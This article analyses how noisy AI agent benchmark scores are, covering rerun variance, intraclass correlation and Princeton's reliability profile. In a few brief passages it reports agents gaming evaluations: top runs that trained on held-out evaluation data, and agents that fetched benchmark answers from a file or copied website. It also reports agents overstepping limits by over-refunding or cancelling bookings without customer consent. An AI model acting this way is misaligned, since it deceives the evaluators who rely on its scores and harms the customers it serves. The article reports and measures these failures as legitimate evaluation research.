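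An error in s also has a large effect, because n depends on the square of s. If the true value is 25% higher than 1.5, a 2-point difference requires 14 runs instead of 9, and if it is 25% lower, 5 runs are enough. Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to estimate the variance from at least 20 pilot runs. Few teams can run a full benchmark that many times, but they can avoid treating a borrowed standard deviation as exact.

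### The luck of which tasks were chosen

All these calculations concern repeated runs of the same tasks, so they don't show how the agents would compare on another 500 problems. More runs cannot reduce that uncertainty. How to divide a budget between tasks and runs is a separate decision.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of uncertainty with much stronger models. They gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five attempts at each of 100 new programming tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. The 95% intervals ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for rerun noise and from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks.

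The top two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 67.3% and 63.7%, with rerun intervals of ±1.9 and ±1.5. Rerun noise alone is unlikely to explain the 3.6-point lead, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on these 100 tasks. But when Vrdoljak and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks, the interval for the lead ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points, so GPT-6 Astra could score higher on a different set of similar tasks.

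These results also suggest that scores still vary from run to run in newer models. The published intervals are for averages of five runs and imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single run, similar to the 0.7 to 1.8 of the older models. The comparison is rough because the newer results cover fewer tasks and use different scoring. The lowest value, for Claude Fable 5.1, is probably low by chance. The model's score on a given task had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs, which should produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in its average over 100 tasks.

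The true spread may be wider for some models, because the researchers discarded and replaced runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would probably have counted many of these runs as failures.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best current models' scores should vary less than those of the three models in the ten-run experiment, because the best models solve almost every task. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, gives its score as 95%. At that level s cannot exceed √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 point, if tasks fail independently. Fifteen runs per agent would then be enough to detect a 1-point difference. Repeated runs cannot fix a more serious weakness in the benchmark, which is that some of its problems are faulty and models may have memorised solutions. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that OpenAI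 stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after finding material faults in 59.4% of 138 problems it audited, and evidence of memorisation.

Noise is a much bigger problem for a team that cares about only one task, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They combined three agents with two open-weight models and ran each combination 52 times. When they compared agents on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent scored better between 28% and 44% of the time. By essentially the same formula as above, telling apart the agents with the widest gap would have taken 39 runs each on one model and 113 on the other.

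Their results also show the danger of reporting only the best run. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation.

### How laboratories and leaderboards report repeated runs

Repeated runs are now common in published results. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). *SWE-Together* (2026) ran seven models twice on each of 109 tasks and reports both pass@1 and pass^2. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made three attempts and reports pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3. Its pass@3 scores are typically two to three times its pass^3 scores.

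The number of runs varies between papers and sometimes within one. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on building and changing web applications, ran the closed models three times and the open ones only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs, so the paper treats the 0.001 gap between their scores as noise. It acknowledges that even three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

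Vrdoljak and colleagues note that the intervals reported for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE (a 2026 benchmark, not the model DeepSWE-preview) cover only variation between reruns. Four models on the DeepSWE leaderboard scored within 0.9 points of one another. If the standard deviation between runs there were 1.5 points, detecting a 0.9-point difference between two models would take 44 runs of each, but the benchmark publishes four outcomes per task.

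Some differences between models are much larger than the reported uncertainty. On APEX-SWE, another coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% ± 6.3, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Other published gaps need more care. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's results on a set of scientific tasks, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, clearly ahead of Opus 5 at 29.0%. But Opus 5's 4.3-point lead over Fable 5, which scored 24.7%, is smaller than one standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent.

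According to Digital Applied, Anthropic averaged most of its coding scores for Fable 5 over five attempts but took competitors' scores from their own reports without rerunning those models. The scaffolds and settings may therefore differ between companies. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, a safety refusal caused Opus 4.8 to take over partway through, so the reported average partly measures Opus 4.8.

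## Sixty-four runs per question: separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

A spread of 1.5 points between complete runs shows that an agent is inconsistent, but not whether it is inconsistent on most tasks or only a few. In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues at the AI search company You.com published an experiment in which they ran agents 64 times on each question. They propose that developers choose sub-agents by intraclass correlation (ICC) as well as accuracy, and write that "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves".

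The questions came from two benchmarks. GAIA questions have short answers that take reasoning, calculation or tools to find. Its public validation set has 53 Level 1 questions, which need at most five steps; 86 Level 2 questions, which need five to ten steps and several tools; and 26 Level 3 questions, which can need any number of steps. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and the researchers drew 50 at random to limit the cost. A language model, o4-mini, decided whether each answer matched the reference answer.

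### Splitting the variance of passes and failures

If μ is the pass@1, the between-task variance, b, is pass^2 − μ², and the within-task variance, w, is μ − pass^2. They add up to μ − μ², which is the variance of all the runs when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The ICC is the between-task share of this total:

ICC = b / (b + w).

Suppose a searcher's chances of success on four lookups are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Its pass@1 is 0.6, so the total variance is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. Its pass^2, the average of the squared chances, is 0.515. So b = 0.515 − 0.36 = 0.155, w = 0.6 − 0.515 = 0.085, and the ICC is 0.155 / 0.24, or about 0.65.

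An agent that solves the same 80 of 100 tasks on every run has an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0.

The within-task variance w also gives the chance that two runs of the same task disagree. One run succeeds and the other fails with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages to 2w over tasks. For the searcher, this chance is 17%.

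Mustahsan and colleagues adopt a scale from clinical research, on which an ICC of 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate and anything lower is poor. Clinicians use ICC to check whether a test's readings for each patient are consistent relative to the differences between patients that it is meant to detect. For agents, tasks take the place of patients, so a high ICC means that the results clearly separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't. If an agent can do nearly all of them, there is little to separate, which is a problem for the rule about sub-agents.

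### Recovering an ICC from published scores

An outsider can sometimes estimate an ICC without seeing the results for each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% over ten runs of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the variance of one run's score is w/500, so

w = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125.

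The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, and the ICC is 1 − 0.1125/0.226, or about 0.50.

This estimate is rough because it depends on the square of a standard deviation calculated from only ten scores. If the true standard deviation were 1.2 points, the ICC would be 0.68. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) warns that the spread of whole-run scores can be quite an inaccurate measure of an agent's randomness, and says that using results for individual questions makes the measure substantially more accurate.

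DeepSWE-preview's five attempts gave mixed results on 37.4% of tasks, and that share contains some of that information. For each task, let v be p(1 − p), which can't be larger than 0.25. The chance that five attempts are mixed is then 5v(1 − v). If every task had the same v, it would have to be 0.081 to produce 37.4%. If every task were either perfectly predictable or a coin flip, the average v would be 0.100. Every other combination falls in between, so w lies between 0.081 and 0.100 and the ICC between 0.56 and 0.64. The first estimate of 0.50 was a little low, probably because those ten scores varied slightly more than usual by chance.

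### Accuracy and ICC on GAIA and FRAMES

The table shows the GAIA results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last two columns follow from the published ICC and between-task variance, since w = b(1 − ICC)/ICC.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 16% |
| Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 11% |
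| Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 12% |
| Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 9% |
| Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 19% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 and the two Claude models could search the web, and GPT-4o ran both with and without search. The other models had no search.

| Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
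|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.4% | 0.655 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 0.689 | 14% |
| GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 0.713 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.8% | 0.663 | 17% |
| GPT-4o without search | 38.2% | 0.712 | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.2% | 0.617 | 18% |

The last column of the FRAMES table uses only accuracy and ICC, because some of the published between-task variances look like misprints. For Qwen3, the printed between-task variance of 0.169 and ICC of 0.617 imply a total variance of 0.274, but the variance of a pass/fail score can't exceed 0.25. A value of about 0.141 would fit both Qwen3's accuracy and its published confidence interval. DeepSeek's row has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

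Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that ICC depends strongly on the type of task. They contrast GPT-4o's ICC of about 0.70 on FRAMES with its 0.30 on GAIA Level 3. For GPT-5 the order is reversed, with 0.496 on FRAMES and 0.629 on Level 3, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

ICC also depends on how much an agent's success rate varies from question to question. On FRAMES, two runs of either agent disagree about 18% of the time, but Qwen3's ICC is 0.62 and GPT-5's is 0.50. GPT-5 is more accurate and gets most questions right, which leaves less room for differences between questions and lowers its ICC.

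### Testing the rule for replacing a sub-agent

The paper's main example of a trustworthy gain is Level 3 of GAIA, where GPT-5 was nearly seven times as accurate as GPT-4o and its ICC was about twice as high. Mustahsan and colleagues call the improvement genuine and ready for deployment. But within-task variance also more than doubled, from 0.044 to 0.094, which means two runs of the same question disagreed about 9% of the time with GPT-4o and 19% with GPT-5.

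Considering successes and failures separately explains both changes. If one run of a random question succeeds, the chance that another run of it also succeeds is 1 − w/μ, which was 34% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5. If the first run fails, the chance that the next one succeeds is w/(1 − μ), which was 5% for GPT-4o and 17% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs agreed so often mainly because they nearly always failed. With GPT-5, a success was much more likely to be repeated and a failure somewhat less likely. Most developers would prefer GPT-5 here, but they can expect its results to change between runs more often than GPT-4o's did.

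At Level 1, GPT-5 had a higher ICC and its runs disagreed less often. At Level 2, its ICC rose by 0.083, but two runs disagreed about as often as before.

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task breaks the rule altogether. Its chances don't vary between tasks, so its ICC is exactly zero. Two of its runs disagree only 2% of the time, and it passes all eight of eight runs on about 92% of tasks. Suppose it were a candidate to replace a searcher that always succeeds on half of the lookups and always fails on the rest. The old searcher has an ICC of 1, so the rule would treat the 49-point gain as untrustworthy. (An agent that never fails has no variance of either kind, and its ICC is zero divided by zero.)

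The same contradiction appears with real models. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. With the more detailed of two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.3% and had an ICC of 0.83, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86.7% and had an ICC of 0.66. Their within-task variances were almost equal, at 0.042 for Sonnet and 0.039 for Gemini. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Gemini would therefore gain 33 percentage points of accuracy with no visible loss of consistency, yet ICC would fall. Qwen-Turbo had the highest ICC in the experiment, 0.95, but solved only 34.7% of the problems.

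ICC can break ties between agents that are equally accurate on the same tasks. In *Randomness in AI Benchmarks*, Mustahsan (2025) compares two agents with 73% accuracy and ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30, and prefers the first for critical uses. Total variance depends only on accuracy, so it is the same for both agents, and the one with the higher ICC must vary less within tasks. Two runs of the same task would produce different outcomes about 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second.

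Even then, the higher ICC has a drawback, because two agents can have the same accuracy and different within-task variances only if one is better on some tasks and worse on others. Agent B, for example, is still a better choice than agent A when the orchestrator can recognise failed lookups and retry them. Developers can raise ICC through better prompts or tools without changing accuracy, as the paper suggests, but the agent must then become less likely to succeed on at least some tasks.

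The word "trustworthy" in the rule also conflates two questions: whether the gain is real and whether the new agent is more consistent. We can check the first with the standard error of the difference. On Level 3, with 64 runs of 26 questions, rerun noise gives the 37.6-point gap a standard error of about 0.9 points, so luck in the runs can't explain it. On FRAMES, GPT-5's 13.8-point lead over GPT-4o with search has a standard error of about 0.7 points for the same 50 questions, so that gain is real too, although GPT-5's ICC was much lower.

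Whether the gain would carry over to other questions depends on how much it varies between questions. Wang recommends comparing two agents on each question and averaging over several runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance for a model scoring near 50%. With both changes, a gap of 2 to 4 points is typically enough, and the test does not use ICC.

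### Why the reported ICC falls as runs are added

Mustahsan and colleagues got higher ICC values when they calculated them from fewer runs. GPT-4o's ICC on Level 3 was 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with all 64. They explain that estimates from few runs overstate the variance between questions, and recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. But the overstatement is predictable, and a small change to the formula removes it.

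The paper estimates b by taking the variance of the task averages. With m runs per task, each average includes some luck, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. On average, therefore, the variance of the task averages comes to

b + w/m.

Agent B's true ICC is zero, because every task has the same 80% chance of success. After two runs of each task, some tasks will have two successes and others one or none, which looks like a difference in difficulty. The variance of the averages is about 0.16/2 = 0.08 and w is 0.16, so the formula gives 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16) = 0.33 instead of zero.

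This bias can be calculated for GAIA by using the 64-run results to work out what the uncorrected formula should give with two runs.

| Questions | Agent | Reported, 64 runs | Expected with 2 runs | Reported, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | GPT-4o | 0.561 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| Level 1 | GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Level 2 | GPT-4o | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Level 2 | GPT-5 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
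| Level 3 | GPT-4o | 0.304 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Level 3 | GPT-5 | 0.629 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

The bias predicts the two-run value to within 0.01 in five of the six rows. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where it predicts a larger fall than the reported drop from 0.428 to 0.304. This gap is unsurprising, since two runs of 26 questions at 6.6% accuracy contain only three or four successes.

To correct the estimate, subtract the luck. If p̂ᵢ is the share of successful runs on task i and V is the variance of these shares (dividing by the number of tasks minus one), then

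estimate of w = the average of [m/(m − 1)] × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

estimate of b = V − (estimate of w)/m.

The ICC is again b/(b + w). Zhou and colleagues use these formulas. When tasks barely differ, the estimate of b can come out slightly negative, and researchers usually set it to zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, uses the same kind of subtraction to estimate how much models differ in ability, because noisy estimates spread out more than the true values do.

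With the correction, GPT-5's ICC on Level 3 is 0.63 whether estimated from two runs or 64. Much of the convergence that led the paper to recommend up to 32 runs therefore came from the bias shrinking as runs were added. Any single estimate from two runs is still noisy, but the number of tasks often matters more. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate ICC on the other half, they missed by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08. Their models each wrote a single program without using tools, so agents on long tasks may need more runs.

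The GAIA Level 3 figures are quite uncertain because they come from only 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of 0.03 or less, but the formula they print gives about 0.001 for GPT-5 on Level 3, which is far too small for so few questions. The standard formula for normally distributed scores gives about 0.07, and the error may well be larger for pass/fail scores. Reaching 0.03 would take roughly 125 questions, even with 64 runs of each.

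This uncertainty undermines a smaller claim in the paper. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.745 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.756, and the paper presents this difference as a sign that better performance brings unpredictability. But with 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the 0.011 difference between them.

### An unchecked judge and a two-minute limit

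Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the judge. Mustahsan and colleagues did not test whether o4-mini gives the same verdict twice, though they expect any inconsistency in its verdicts to contribute minimally. Small error rates matter when an agent nearly always fails. If the judge reversed 2% of its verdicts at random, those mistakes would account for about 40% of GPT-4o's within-task variance on Level 3, but they would not explain GPT-5's much larger variance.

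Model judges can be far less consistent than that when they grade quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from the judges' randomness. Matching an answer to a reference is easier than grading quality, so o4-mini was probably more consistent. Its instructions were also to check whether the reference answer was "present" in the response, so a judge might pass an agent that lists several candidates if one of them is correct.

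If the judge always rejects a correct answer to one question, that question looks like one the agent consistently fails. The error lowers accuracy without adding any within-task variance.

The 120-second limit, after which a run counts as a failure, can raise or lower ICC. A question that takes about two minutes to research will time out in some runs and not in others, so the agent looks inconsistent. One that always takes three minutes will fail every time. The paper doesn't report how many runs timed out, so readers can't tell how much of the variation came from slow responses.

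### Reporting an ICC so that others can use it

ICC is useful for deciding how far to trust one run as a guide to which tasks an agent can do. Suppose developers want to find the questions that their searcher fails and send them to a person. If its ICC is 0.30, results from a single run will sort the questions badly. The reliability of an average over k runs is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

which rises to 0.77 with eight runs. ICC also limits what repetition can do for the overall score if the tasks are a sample from a larger set. Zhou and colleagues show that unlimited runs of the same tasks can reduce the score's variance by a factor of at most 1/ICC. For their median model that factor was 1.34, which narrows a confidence interval by about 14%.

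Researchers who publish an ICC should also state what the groups are. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which agents try to make money, reports an ICC of 0.626 from ten runs per model. Its groups are models, so a high value means that the benchmark distinguishes good models from bad ones. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared 432 configurations of an agent on scientific tasks and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Neither figure is comparable to GPT-5's 0.629 on Level 3.

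Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" to accompany results. It lists the benchmark and its version, the model and its settings, the number of runs and how the random seeds were chosen, the difficulty level, the scoring rules and any known limitations. It also includes accuracy with a 95% interval, the ICC and its variant, and a standard error between questions. The card has no line for the number of tasks, the treatment of timeouts or within-task variance, although another part of the paper recommends reporting the variance. The card should include all three, because a reader can't interpret an ICC without them.

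The card should also show what its confidence interval covers. The paper reports GPT-5's Level 3 score as 44.2%, with an interval of about ±16 points. That interval reflects how much the 26 questions differ, so it suits a claim about other questions like them. For repeated runs of the same 26 questions, the interval is only ±1.5 points. The formula in the paper's text would give ±2.4 points, which suits neither purpose because the formula treats all 1,664 runs as independent.

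## Fifteen models under repetition and disturbance: the Princeton reliability profile

Pass^k and ICC measure how much an agent's results vary while its instructions and tools stay the same. But in everyday use, people word the same request differently, websites time out, and software updates change how databases format dates. In the 2026 conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with and without such disturbances.

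The Princeton reliability profile covers four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how little harm it does when something goes wrong. The profile has twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

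The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Each worked as a single agent on the 165 public GAIA questions and on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that remained after those with faulty answer keys were removed. The protocol called for five runs of every task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. That setting doesn't make runs identical, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that it may make agents look more reliable than they would be at a higher temperature. They then tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, with random tool faults and with altered data formats.

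They also had to stop agents from finding the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's dashboard, explains that in earlier GAIA runs the agent had access to a file containing the correct answer and often went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. The final version removes the answer from the file and blocks common sites that host copies.

### Agreement between runs

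If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04, whether most of the runs succeed or fail.

An agent whose success depends on the toss of a coin might seem to deserve a score of 0. But five tosses all agree one time in 16, split 4–1 five times in 16 and split 3–2 ten times in 16. The agent's expected score is therefore

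(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04) / 16 = 0.2.

With K runs, the coin-flip agent scores 1/K on average, so scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable. An evaluator can remove this floor by replacing the score C with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1), which on average equals 1 − 4w, where w is the within-task variance.

This affects the dashboard because its tau-bench figures seem to come from three runs per task, not five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy, which matches 62 successes in 78 conversations, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 conversations, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, a coin-flip agent would score 0.33 on average.

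With three runs, each task with mixed results scores exactly 1/9, so we can also calculate how many tasks were mixed. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that five of its 26 tasks were mixed. The score of 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* means six, and the 0.761 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* means seven. By this measure, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is almost as consistent as GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 passed all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, while Haiku did so on three at most and was consistent mainly because it failed repeatedly.

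Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. A fairer test compares models with similar accuracy, such as Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both solve roughly 80% of tasks according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84 for Flash and 0.83 for Pro, and on tau-bench it is 0.86 for Flash and 0.79 for Pro. The tau-bench gap is two tasks, so these figures show only that the smaller model is about as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but they don't test this explanation.

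An earlier version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, and four readers pointed out the mistake. The old formula, which still appears in Princeton's *Methodology*, divides the sample variance of a task's runs by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the task's observed success rate. Because sample variance has K − 1 in the denominator, where K is the number of runs, the ratio is K/(K − 1) for any task with both successes and failures, or 1.25 with five runs. Subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, which the software set to zero. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with three, and the overall score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The corrected formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have.

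Two other measures compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. The first is based on how often each type of action occurs. The second is based on the number of changes needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, relative to the length of the longer list. Suppose one run searches, opens a page and calculates, while another searches, calculates and opens a page. The first measure gives 1 and the second gives 0.33.

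All 15 models scored higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 0.81 for mix and 0.61 for order on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning, although some of the gap is built into the measures, because any change in the mix also changes the sequence, which can also change through reordering alone.

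The amount of work varied too. Gemini 3.5 Flash's resource score of 0.69 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37% of the average, across quantities such as cost, time and number of calls.

### Rewordings and tool faults

For each kind of disturbance,

robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / normal accuracy,

with a maximum of 1.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For example, a formal question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

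On GAIA, Princeton's rewording scores, which measure the share of accuracy a model keeps after rewording, range from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy, falling from 46.7% to about 32%, while its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept 88%. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest score, but its accuracy was only 12.9% to begin with, so it lost about 4 points.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were less sensitive to rewording on tau-bench than on GAIA. They suggest that a reworded GAIA question can start an agent on a different line of research, whereas a customer-service agent has fewer actions to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, keeping 86% of its accuracy on GAIA and 84% on tau-bench.

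The rewording may have caused some of the failures. In an example from a more heavily reworded set, a customer's "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", though the agent still had to book the right number of checked bags. The main results use the hurried style instead, but the only filter for meaning or completeness that the paper describes removes rewordings shorter than ten characters.

Tool faults seemed to do much less damage. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. Changes to data formats, such as writing "2024-01-15" as "January 15, 2024", also had little effect on GAIA, where every model kept at least 91%. Some models lost more on tau-bench, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, kept 85%.

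The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. A program intercepted the agent's calls and triggered a fault in each with probability 0.2. In Rabanser and colleagues' code outline, the same program then tries to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. If it makes 20 calls, it has about a 35% chance of seeing any fault.

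Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, because the tool timed out or returned an error message. None of the seven types was a plausible wrong answer. A searcher that receives an error message can search again, but one that receives the wrong emperor's birth year may have no reason to.

### Confidence as a warning sign

An orchestrator could use a searcher's confidence to decide whether to accept a result or order another search. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because users usually can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities.

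Their main measure of predictability comes from the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)².

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Exaggerating its confidence can't improve its expected score.

Good confidence ratings have two qualities. Calibration means that the ratings match the success rate, so an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. It is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and rates every task at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but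 an orchestrator cannot use its ratings to decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and that Claude models do especially well. On GAIA, calibration scores range from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.97 for the best model. Discrimination has improved less, and on GAIA it fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79.

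A higher calibration score can result from higher accuracy alone. If an agent always claims to be 100% certain, its calibration score equals its accuracy. On tau-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59.0% and a calibration score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8% and 0.81. Both calibration scores are almost exactly what the models would get by always claiming certainty, so the newer model may be no better at judging its own work.

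GPT-5.5 shows more of a real improvement. On tau-bench its calibration was 0.89 and its discrimination 0.72, compared with 0.73 and 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But the discrimination figure comes from only 16 failed conversations, and GPT-5.5's predictability score of 0.844 is barely above the 0.837 it would get by reporting 79.5% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to raise their accuracy on tau-bench by dropping low-confidence answers. A developer should test a searcher's confidence on the searcher's own tasks before using it to decide which results to trust.

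### Why safety stays outside the average

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding too much money or cancelling a booking without the customer's agreement. It also rated how serious each violation was. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst violation in each run counts. Then

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

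On tau-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 conversations, with an average severity of 0.60, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 conversations and scored 0.55. Across the models, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. If safety made up a quarter of the score, serious harm in 1% of conversations would lower the total by only 0.0025, which the agent could offset by being slightly more consistent in how long it takes.

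Even a separate safety score can hide severe failures, because it multiplies frequency by severity. One high-severity violation in 100 conversations gives a score of 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs a list of the severe failures that describes what happened in each.

It also needs far more than 78 conversations. A failure that occurs at random in 1% of conversations has a 46% chance of not appearing in a test of 78. Aviation, one of the industries the profile draws on, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

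A small test can also make a minor difference look like a real decline in safety. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint that rules out any decline. GPT-5.5 has a slightly lower safety score on tau-bench than GPT-5.2 (0.962 against 0.968), but it broke a rule in only one more conversation, five against four. A developer would learn more from reading those nine conversations than from comparing the scores.

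### How much reliability improved

The table shows seven of the models on tau-bench, in order of release.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
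| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.84 on tau-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

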